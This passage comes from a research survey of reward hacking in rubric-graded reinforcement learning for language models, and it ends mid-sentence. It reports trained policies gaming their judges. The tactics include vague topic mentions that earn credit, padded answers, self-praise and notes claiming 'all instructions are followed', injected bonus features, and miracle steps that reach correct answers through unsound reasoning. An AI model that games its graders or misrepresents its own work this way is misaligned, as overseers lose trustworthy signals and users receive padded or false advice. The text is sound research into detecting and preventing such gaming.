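On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost 1.5 points, or 19% of its gain according to the paper's table (the text gives 25%). This is a milder form of the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. The policy still finished well above its starting point. The larger effect of the weak judge was that the policy improved less, finishing 3.9 points below the one trained with the strong judge.

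HealthBench is a useful check because physicians wrote its criteria and its grader, GPT-4.1, was neither a training judge nor a panel member. But it is still a rubric scored by a language model, so it can miss what rubrics tend to miss. When the panel members compared whole answers without a rubric, they usually preferred the untrained model even to the policy trained with the strong judge.

### How judges find content that is not there

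The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the training judge's and panel's explanations for their verdicts, then wrote one sentence on why the training judge was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three main types, each with two subtypes.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge matched the criterion too loosely. The examples in the table are invented.

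| The judge's mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a two-part requirement | 32.9% | Says to take ibuprofen with food and to stop if stools turn black | "Take ibuprofen with food." |
| Accepts too few items | 3.1% | Names three warning signs of a stroke | Names a drooping face and slurred speech |
| Infers a claim from context | 17.9% | Says not to drive for 24 hours after sedation | "Rest at home and have someone stay with you." |
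| Accepts a claim without the required reason | 16.6% | Advises against aspirin for a child with flu because of Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction | "Do not give your child aspirin." |
| Accepts a related but different concept | 8.3% | Identifies iron deficiency as the likely cause | "You may have anaemia." |
| Checks only the topic | 21.1% | Says that the antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner | "Antibiotics and warfarin can interact." |

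The grading prompt included an instruction against the most common of these mistakes: judges were to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. The exception was lists of examples introduced by words such as "including", where an answer did not have to cover every item. Each judge marked all the criteria for an answer in a single call.

The warfarin example shows how a policy can earn points without learning any medicine. A policy that does not know whether the antibiotic strengthens or weakens warfarin's effect can still write that the two interact. That sentence is short and hard to fault, and if the judge accepts it, it earns as many points as the specific claim. The policy then becomes more likely to mention related topics in general terms. Answers did grow more under the weak judge. In medicine they became 4.1 times as long as at the start, compared with 2.8 times under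 the strong judge, and in science 2.4 times as long, compared with 1.6.

Some of these mistakes are more serious than others. A parent who reads "Do not give your child aspirin" will do the right thing without knowing about Reye's syndrome. A patient who hears only about anaemia, which has many causes, may get the wrong treatment. The exploitation rate weights both cases by their rubric points, so it measures how much credit is undeserved, not how much harm the omission would do.

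GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both judges and barely changed between domains or over the course of training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect a basic difficulty in applying rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model. The evidence for this is limited, because both judges are OpenAI models and a third OpenAI model described their mistakes. If the conclusion is right, a better judge will give less undeserved credit but of the same kinds, and a policy that trains for long enough could still learn to earn it.

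### Adding a known bias to a judge

The experiments with the panel show hacking under way but cannot say exactly when it began or which of a judge's many preferences caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, approached the problem from the other side and gave a judge a preference of their own choosing. They call the set-up CHERRL, for "Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL". It adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

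reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score comes from a judge applying the rubric. The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers train the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the total and record the two parts separately. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, serves as both judges.

They tested four kinds of feature: particular words, a friendly tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They added each one separately to training on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, for a total of eight runs.

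To find when hacking began, Wang and colleagues tracked the average gap between the total reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. The gap depends only on the bonus, so mistakes in the clean score cannot distort it. A gap of 0.10, for example, means that 20% of answers earned the bonus. The researchers counted hacking as having begun once both measures had passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that most combinations gave.

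The odds ratio in the next table compares how common a feature is in good and poor answers early in training. An answer counts as good here if its clean score is above 0.5. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain a feature, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90), or 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
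|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly, reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words related to "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Friendly tone | No hacking | – |
| HealthBench | Fixed layout | No hacking | – |

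Most of these dates are fairly precise, but for the three-part layout the 12 combinations gave steps from 301 to 443.

Wang and colleagues explain the differences with two properties of a bias, one of which is discoverability, or how soon the policy finds it. Features that often appear in good answers spread early, because training on the clean score already makes good answers more common. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so training on the clean score discouraged it and the policy took much longer to find it. The paper also offers a simpler explanation that fits the two runs without hacking. A friendly closing is rare in answers to formatting instructions, and a rigid layout is rare in medical advice, so the policy seldom earned the bonus by chance.

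The link between the odds ratio and the starting date rests on only six runs and depends on how many steps are used to calculate the ratio. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the ratio is 0.78 for "feel free" and 1.01 for the three-part layout. By that measure the layout should have spread first, but it took more than three times as long. How often a feature occurs at the start may matter at least as much as whether it occurs in good answers.

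Exploitability is how fast the policy uses a bias once it has found it. In five of the six runs with hacking, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. A policy can exploit a preference only as fast as it can learn to satisfy it, and the layout was harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded every time with the chosen words and 95% of the time with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the layout.

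In the "feel free" run, hacking began earlier with a larger bonus, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The layout spread equally slowly with all three bonuses.

### The damage from known biases

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained policies on HealthBench. The untrained model scored 42.8, and training on the clean score raised this to 47.4. The policy trained with a bonus for "feel free" scored 44.4, and the one trained with a bonus for a friendly closing scored 43.2, so both lost much of the benefit of training but still scored above the untrained model. The policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored only 36.1.

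Self-praise took the policy the longest to find and was by far the most harmful of these biases. A friendly closing, by contrast, takes up one sentence and does not change the medical advice. The self-praise run shows that a developer cannot treat a few hundred trouble-free steps as evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

On IFBench, a test of following instructions, all three policies that had learned to hack on VerInstruct scored below the untrained model's 31.7. The two trained to use the favoured words or layout each scored 27.3, and the one trained to praise itself scored 23.7. Yet on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, above both the untrained model (10.3) and the policy trained on the clean score (8.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that the comparing model shared some of the preferences that the policy had learned to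 satisfy. If so, a developer relying on Arena-Hard would have picked one of the worst policies.

This experiment shows cause more clearly than the panel experiment, because only the bonus differs between a biased run and the clean one. It is also more artificial, because the bonus is worth half the full range of the clean score, while a real judge's preferences are likely to be weaker and mixed together. The clean judge must also have biases of its own. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean judge is therefore accurate enough to show a large decline but not a subtle one.

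### The preferences of ordinary judges

Judges have preferences of this kind even when no one has added them. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models on LLMBar, a set of paired answers for which people have marked the better one. On the adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the models agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing, even though each model saw every pair in both orders. On the easy pairs, the median model was right 89% of the time.

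Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time on the adversarial part, so much of the failure comes from judges preferring longer answers. The 45.6% figure is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, since the test's designers chose pairs that would mislead judges. Across eight sets of paired answers, the same models averaged 62.5%. The adversarial figure matters more for training, because training also favours answers that look better to the judge than they are.

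Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the judge models often contained the information they needed to choose the right answer. A small classifier that read a judge's internal activations chose correctly 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% of the time after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. But in two tests where judges scored single answers against a rubric, the classifier did no better than the judges' own scores. Scoring answers one at a time keeps a judge from directly comparing their lengths, which misleads it on LLMBar, but a longer answer still has more chances to touch on a topic listed in the rubric.

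A label attached to an answer can change a judge's verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to general questions, with a line saying when each answer had been written. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and in 42% when the dates were swapped. Labeling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted its choices by 18 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash also preferred answers with the recent date, but the dates shifted its choices by only 16 points, compared with 30 for GPT-4o.

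Neither model's explanations ever mentioned the labels; they cited clarity or completeness instead. This is a problem for anyone who uses a judge's explanations to diagnose its mistakes, as Mahmoud and colleagues did when they classified the 53,447 cases. GPT-4o-mini might have passed a vague sentence about warfarin because the answer sounded authoritative, and then explained the verdict by pointing to the topic. The classification is more reliable on what the answers lacked than on why the judge overlooked it.

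Judges can also favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often a judge passes criteria that an answer fails, and compared the rate for the judge's own answers with the rate for answers from unrelated models. On HealthBench, where the majority verdict of five judges served as the reference, GPT-5 made this mistake 54% more often with its own answers, but Llama 4 Maverick made it 29% less often with its own.

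This self-preference appears even when a program can check the criteria. On a coding benchmark where each criterion was a software test, 8 of 12 judges were significantly more lenient towards code they had written. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' total scores by up to 10 points, and it was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. On a test of following instructions, a vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. In training, the bias matters most when the judge is related to the model being trained, because the judge may then favour every answer it scores.

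Details of the grading prompt also affect a judge's marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* lists studies in which the order of the criteria or the symbols used for the scores systematically shifted the marks.

### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

A rubric does help with inconsistent verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed judges pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the verdict depended on the order. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent on 16.4% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 50.2% when a single model had written all the answers, as happens in training. Twenty graduate students were inconsistent on 33.2% of these single-model pairs, but a different student judged each order, so that figure includes ordinary disagreement between people.

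Feng and colleagues suspected that judges were changing their standards from one pair of answers to the next, so they had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. This reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%. It also reduced contradictions within whole rankings by 11.0%, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Consistency makes model comparisons repeatable, but it does not make the verdicts right, and in training it can have a drawback. A judge that passes a vague sentence about warfarin every time gives the policy a more dependable reward for writing it than a judge that passes it at random. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, consistent errors did the most damage. A fixed rubric is therefore most useful if it reduces a judge's mistakes as well as its variability, but Feng and colleagues measured only the variability.

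### How far to trust the reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel's unanimous verdict as correct when they calculate the exploitation rate. They describe the rate as a lower bound because they count an error only when all three models reject a criterion. This protects against one model's mistake but not against mistakes all three share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones.

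Shared errors could make the rate too low or too high. If the panel and the training judge both accept a false claim, the rate omits it. If all three panel members read a criterion too literally, the rate includes a reasonable verdict as exploitation.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain. They used macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that gives passes and failures equal weight.

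| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members, individually | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel, unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' verdicts confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weakest judge, which supports the main comparison. But they also show GPT-OSS-120B performing about as well as the panel, so its disagreements with the panel, which produced exploitation rates of 15% to 28%, may include many cases in which the panel was wrong. The rise from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o-mini is harder to attribute to panel errors, because the panel's standard stayed the same throughout. The HealthBench score also slipped after step 200, while GPT-4o-mini's own score was still rising.

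The experts marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policies. They might agree with the panel less on the long, vague answers that training produced, and the exploitation rate depends on those answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. Their largest policy had 32 billion parameters and the one in CHERRL had 4 billion, so neither experiment shows how quickly a leading company's model would find the same mistakes.

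## Rubrics that leave out what makes an answer bad

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give the worse answer the higher score, because a rubric includes only what its author thought to write down. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge reduced undeserved credit, but no judge can apply a missing criterion. To find out how much the criteria miss, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same judges compare the same answers with and without the rubric.

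### Judging the same answers twice

The untrained Qwen2.5-7B and the medical policy trained under the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, both answered 500 prompts. The three models of the reference panel judged the answers in two ways. In rubric-based judging, they checked each answer against the criteria for that prompt. In rubric-free judging, they received only the question and the two answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 for completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, then gave an overall score that could weigh these qualities in any way. Each judge received every pair in both orders.

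The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. Both methods produced a clear winner by majority vote on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it, while the reverse happened on only 8.

| Rubric-free mark (1–7) | Untrained | Trained | Change |
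|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training made the answers more complete but worse in every other respect, with only a small decline in safety. Each of the three judges gave the trained policy lower overall scores.

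The training judge still mattered. In a similar comparison with GPT-5.4 as the judge, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 after training under the weak judge and by 0.95 after training under the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The strong judge prevented more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths of it in science. In science, the policy trained under the strong judge won 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

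### What the criteria reward

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to what the rubrics contain. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and meets an absence-based criterion by avoiding a fault. The researchers also classed criteria as absence-based if the judge must check whether the answer is true.

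| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
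| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group. Presence-based criteria gained 14.9 points and absence-based ones lost 2.0. The largest gain, 34.9 points, was for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Specific claims, which require knowledge, gained only 12.5 points.

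The low weight on absence-based criteria cannot be the whole explanation. Given the changes in the table, those criteria would have needed about 88% of the weight for the trained policy to score below the untrained one. Scores on them barely fell, even though judges working without the rubric considered the decline in quality large. This calculation does not predict the effect of reweighting, because a policy trained with different weights would have written different answers. But it does suggest that the absence-based criteria were poor at detecting the faults, in addition to carrying little weight.

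Some criteria with negative points penalise missing content rather than bad content. The haemophilia rubric, for example, deducts 10 points for failing to direct the user to emergency help, so an answer can avoid the penalty only by including that advice. Counting negative criteria would therefore overstate how much a rubric discourages bad content.

HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. On HealthBench conversations, the same policy's overall mark from the rubric-free judges fell by only 0.24, which Mahmoud and colleagues consider consistent with their explanation. But the policy had trained on other rubrics and the judges never saw HealthBench's, so the balance of those rubrics cannot explain the smaller drop. A more likely reason is that the answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on the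 other prompts.

### Why faults are harder to list

A rubric writer can find most of what an answer should contain in a good reference answer. Faults are harder to list in advance because they depend on what the policy will write, and an answer can be false, misleading or beside the point in endless ways. The instructions that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model show how rubrics can leave faults out. They asked for "pitfall" criteria, but these cover common omissions as well as mistakes. They also made conciseness an optional criterion, to be included only "if brevity is valued".

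In the earlier example, stating a dose earned 3 points and making a false claim lost 4, so adding an invented dose lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.67. Without the criterion about false claims, adding the invented dose would raise the score from 0.63 to 1.00, and even a judge that makes no mistakes would have to give full marks.

Even with the penalty, guessing can raise the expected score. Suppose the policy's guess at the dose is right with probability *p*. Stating a dose always earns 3 points and loses 4 if the dose is wrong, so the expected gain is 3 − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/4. A policy that guesses correctly one time in three will therefore learn to guess, although most patients would then read a wrong dose. The penalty would have to be 30 points to deter every guess that is less than 90% likely to be right. If the judge notices only half of the false doses,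 a penalty of 4 never deters guessing.

A criterion such as "makes no false claim" also applies to the answer as a whole, so the policy loses 4 points for the first false claim and none for any others. After that, each extra sentence may still earn credit on other criteria but can't lose more points on this one.

*CARE* (2026), which proposes updating rubrics during training, distinguishes rubrics with incomplete coverage from criteria that contain a loophole. Rewriting a criterion can close a loophole, such as giving credit for any dose, but incomplete coverage calls for a new criterion.

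### Longer answers with more false claims

During training under the strong judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and came to include more factual claims, both true and false. Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through eight checkpoints. When an answer met more presence-based criteria than usual for its prompt, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to make more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was not correlated with meeting these criteria (−0.01). Meeting absence-based criteria was unrelated to length.

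These figures suggest that the answers got worse mainly because they contained more claims. If one claim in ten is false regardless of the answer's length, an answer with 10 claims contains one false claim on average, and an answer with 28 contains about three.

Following each prompt separately removes the effect of some questions being harder than others, but not trends that all prompts share. Answer length, the number of claims and rubric scores all rose during training, so they would correlate even if none of them affected the others.

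Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained the same model on the same 12,519 medical prompts, but with a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Scores on presence-based criteria rose 15.0 points, while scores on absence-based criteria fell 3.2. The answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one on only 3.1% of prompts. The effect was again milder in science, where the trained model's win rate was 38.6%.

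In one example, a person asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model answered, wished the reader well, signed off as "Qwen" and then started again under a new heading. It did this repeatedly and recommended the same three antihistamines four times. When a rubric only scores whether listed items are present, repetition doesn't lower the score, and each new attempt is another chance to include one of those items.

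In one science problem, the task was to calculate the work done by a force on a particle moving around a circle. The policy correctly calculated 2π. It then added a check that wrongly described the force as conservative, which would make the work zero, and finished by repeating 2π. The answer would meet a criterion that requires the correct result with or without the false check.

### Padding and self-praise

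Two teams had described similar habits in 2025. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, on writing and other open-ended tasks. Early in training, the model learned to exploit particular criteria without getting better. The team examined answers with unusually high rewards and found that some opened by praising the user's question, and some included praise of the answer itself, such as a note calling it comprehensive and well structured. They then built a filter that gave any such answer a score of zero.

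*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, during which the model added sentences such as "all instructions are followed". In one example, a teacher asks for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model writes them and adds a note in brackets after each, saying which of the teacher's requirements it meets. It then revises one joke and reprints the whole set, more than once. When the team added two criteria to the rubric, one against artifacts such as long self-evaluation and one against answers that break off mid-sentence, the model gave just the five jokes.

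Both papers illustrate these habits with examples but don't count them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, counted them in a policy trained on science questions. The policy had first learned from answers written by a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. One flagged answer, which was supposed to derive a physics formula, included claims that the derivation was present and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long. It got a perfect score. When the same judge re-marked the flagged answers under an instruction not to credit such claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

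That collapse was mostly due to the judge, which credited a derivation that the answer did not contain. But if the five kindergarten jokes meet the teacher's requirements, a judge is right to pass them, and a rubric drawn only from those requirements gives no reason to penalize the notes. The same habit can therefore exploit either a judge that accepts unsupported claims or a gap in the rubric, and a stronger judge doesn't fix the gap.

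Rubric training can make answers shorter. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on 321 prompts from *AdvancedIF*, whose criteria include limits on length and bans on certain content. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while answers became 33% shorter. The experiment is small, and the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best checkpoint. It still supports the idea that whether answers grow longer depends on what the criteria reward.

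### Judges without a rubric are proxies too

The claim that training made the answers worse rests on rubric-free judging, which has its own weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against the verdicts of medical and scientific experts, but those experts had marked single criteria and had not compared whole answers, so the 78.4% figure has not been checked against human judgment.

The prompt for the rubric-free judges also favours shorter answers. It defines factual correctness by counting errors: an answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, one with three or four gets a 3, and one with five or more gets a 1. A longer answer can therefore lose marks even if the same proportion of its claims is true. The prompt also requires judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many doctors would agree with that rule, but it means the scoring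 instructions partly determine the result.

Changing the judging prompt can reverse the result. Ryu and colleagues tested several versions of their method with a second rubric-free judging prompt. One policy, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, beat the untrained model on 20.7% of prompts under the first wording and 88.6% under the second. They did not include ordinary rubric training in this check, so its win rate of 3.1% may also depend on the wording.

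Other evidence makes it unlikely that the judges simply prefer short answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that judges tend to prefer longer answers unless instructed otherwise. Under the first wording, the best policy that Ryu and colleagues trained for win rate beat the untrained model on 68.0% of prompts. Its answers were 45% longer and got lower marks for conciseness, but these judges accepted extra length when the additions were useful.

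### Separating the explanations

The decline in the strong-judge medical run has at least four possible explanations. The rubrics may lack penalties for bad content. Length alone may cause the decline, regardless of the criteria. GPT-OSS-120B still gave some undeserved credit, which may account for part of the decline. Or the judges may give low ratings to answers that patients and doctors would find helpful. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. They trained each configuration only once, so chance differences between runs could also affect the size of the gap.

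An experiment to tell these apart would train the same model on the same prompts with four rewards, several times each:

- the original rubrics;
- the original rubrics plus absence-based criteria written for each prompt;
- the original rubrics plus presence-based criteria of the same number and weight;
- the original rubrics with a limit on length.

Physicians would then compare whole answers without knowing which model wrote them. If missing penalties are the cause, the second policy should beat the third, which controls for the longer rubric. If length is the cause, the fourth should do as well as the second. Repeating all four with a more accurate training judge would show how much of the decline comes from the original judge's errors. If physicians preferred the first policy to the untrained model, the problem would be the rubric-free judges.

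Ryu and colleagues ran part of this experiment. Increasing the weights of the existing absence-based criteria raised the win rate against the untrained model from 3.1% to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, raised it only to 4.3%. For the policy that reached 68.0%, the reward also depended on the share of its sentences that were both necessary and correct.

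All of these policies had the same training judge, so the reward caused most of the difference. The results range from 4.3% to 68.0% even though both rewards call for necessary and correct content, probably because a single fault is enough to fail a criterion that covers the whole answer. If all 16 answers to a prompt contain at least one false claim, they all lose the same points, and the comparison within the group cancels the penalty. A reward that counts sentences still distinguishes an answer with two false claims from one with ten.

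The model trained with the successful reward scored 4.81 for factual correctness, well above the 3.77 from ordinary rubric training but no better than the untrained model's 4.90. The reward also cut the average answer from 9,195 to 3,533 characters. Because the comparison included no model trained with only a length limit, such a limit might have achieved much of the same recovery.

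## Narrow definitions of a correct answer

Grading an answer only as right or wrong amounts to using a rubric with one criterion, which can leave out even more than the rubrics described so far. Developers commonly count a mathematical solution as correct if its final answer matches a key, a program if it passes its tests, and an open-ended answer if it agrees with one reference answer. They also tend to give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a mistake. These definitions make scoring easy and repeatable, but they give full marks to some bad answers and none to some good ones.

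### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One school problem describes a move with three steps: reflect a point in the horizontal axis, shift it up by 2, then reflect it in the vertical axis. After six moves the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. Two moves return any point to where it was, so six do as well, and the answer is (−7, −1). A model trained only on final answers got this right by accident. It counted each step as a whole move, so it undid two moves instead of six, which gives the same point because both numbers are even.

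Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call such solutions false positives. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Four annotators then examined its correct answers and sorted the unsound reasoning into six types.

| Type of error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
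| Neglected precondition | 34 | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero, which it happens not to be |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Tests a rule for 1, 2 and 3, then declares it true for every number |
| Miracle step | 21 | Solves an equation, gets −827, and writes the correct value, 73, on the next line |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which the largest one happens to be |
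| Irrelevant error | 15 | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

Some of these errors are minor. A teacher might take off one mark if a student doesn't check that *x* is not zero. A miracle step is more serious because it leaves no argument to mark.

To find out where the miraculous values came from, Yuan and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different numbers picked at random would include the correct answer only 6.4% of the time.

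The 64 included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. The researchers suspect that the model memorised many answers during pretraining, though they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The model may also work out part of an answer without writing it down. In either case, a leap to the right answer earns the same reward as a derivation, so training reinforces both.

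Final answers are least informative when a model gets many attempts. Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts is right. A program that guessed AIME answers at random would score about 64%, since its chance of getting every attempt wrong is 0.999^1024, or 36%. The model trained on final answers scored about 58%. Its score fell to 26.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro also checked the reasoning.

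Larger models make these mistakes too. Yuan and colleagues chose 32 problems that their small model had solved only by unsound reasoning and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Four of GPT-5's 29 correct answers rested on unsound reasoning, as did 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the 32 were chosen.

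### Scoring the whole solution

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is a ten-point rubric for each problem that covers the whole solution. Their model rubric is for a proof that four given points form a square:

- 1 point for stating the goal and the properties that will establish it;
- 6 points for calculating and checking those properties, such as four equal sides and a right angle;
- 3 points for citing the theorem that connects the properties to the conclusion, stating the conclusion, and leaving no gap in the logic.

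A student who shows only that the four sides are equal cannot get all 6 points for the properties, because a rhombus also has four equal sides. The points do not depend on the method, so a proof that uses the diagonals can score as well as one that uses the sides. The instructions for writing rubrics ban vague terms such as "rigor" and require actions that a marker can observe.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and scored sample solutions against them. The team trained a small model to reproduce those scores and used it as the judge. They trained Qwen3-4B twice on about 9,000 problems, with the same settings, rewarding final answers in one run and the rubric score in the other.

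| | Rewarded for final answers | Rewarded by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Pass@1024, answer only | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024, Pass@1024, reasoning checked | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant errors | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Irrelevant errors became more common, which the team attributes to longer derivations with more chances for small slips. The rubric also improved the score for final answers alone, even though only the other policy trained on that score. Partial credit is a likely reason. A solution that is sound except for one slip near the end earns nothing under the answer key but may earn 7 or 8 points under the rubric, so the policy can learn from problems it cannot yet solve.

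Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, provided the scores that the judge learned from, and checked the reasoning in the final test. A shared preference could therefore have inflated the result. Human annotators found that Gemini identified unsound solutions well (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect) and did not favour the rubric-trained model. The small judge was less reliable, with an F1 score of 0.69, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound. A policy could learn to produce more such solutions, and 200 training steps may be too few to show it.

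The rubric-trained model also wrote longer solutions. Yuan and colleagues deny that this is reward hacking, because longer solutions were less likely to pass the check on reasoning (a correlation of −0.24). The correlation doesn't rule out reward hacking, because it could arise from harder problems, which need longer solutions and produce more mistakes. If the judge overrated long solutions, the effect would appear in the relationship between length and reward, which the −0.24 figure doesn't measure.

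As the team acknowledges, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from Gemini, because it did not test Gemini as a judge without rubrics. The method also still needs an answer key, because the team discarded problems where Gemini's solution disagreed with the reference answer. No such filter is available for a question like whether people have free will.

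### "I don't know" and wrong answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked a leading open-weight model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper argues that ordinary scoring encourages such plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations.

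Let *p* be the probability that a model's best guess is right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, then:

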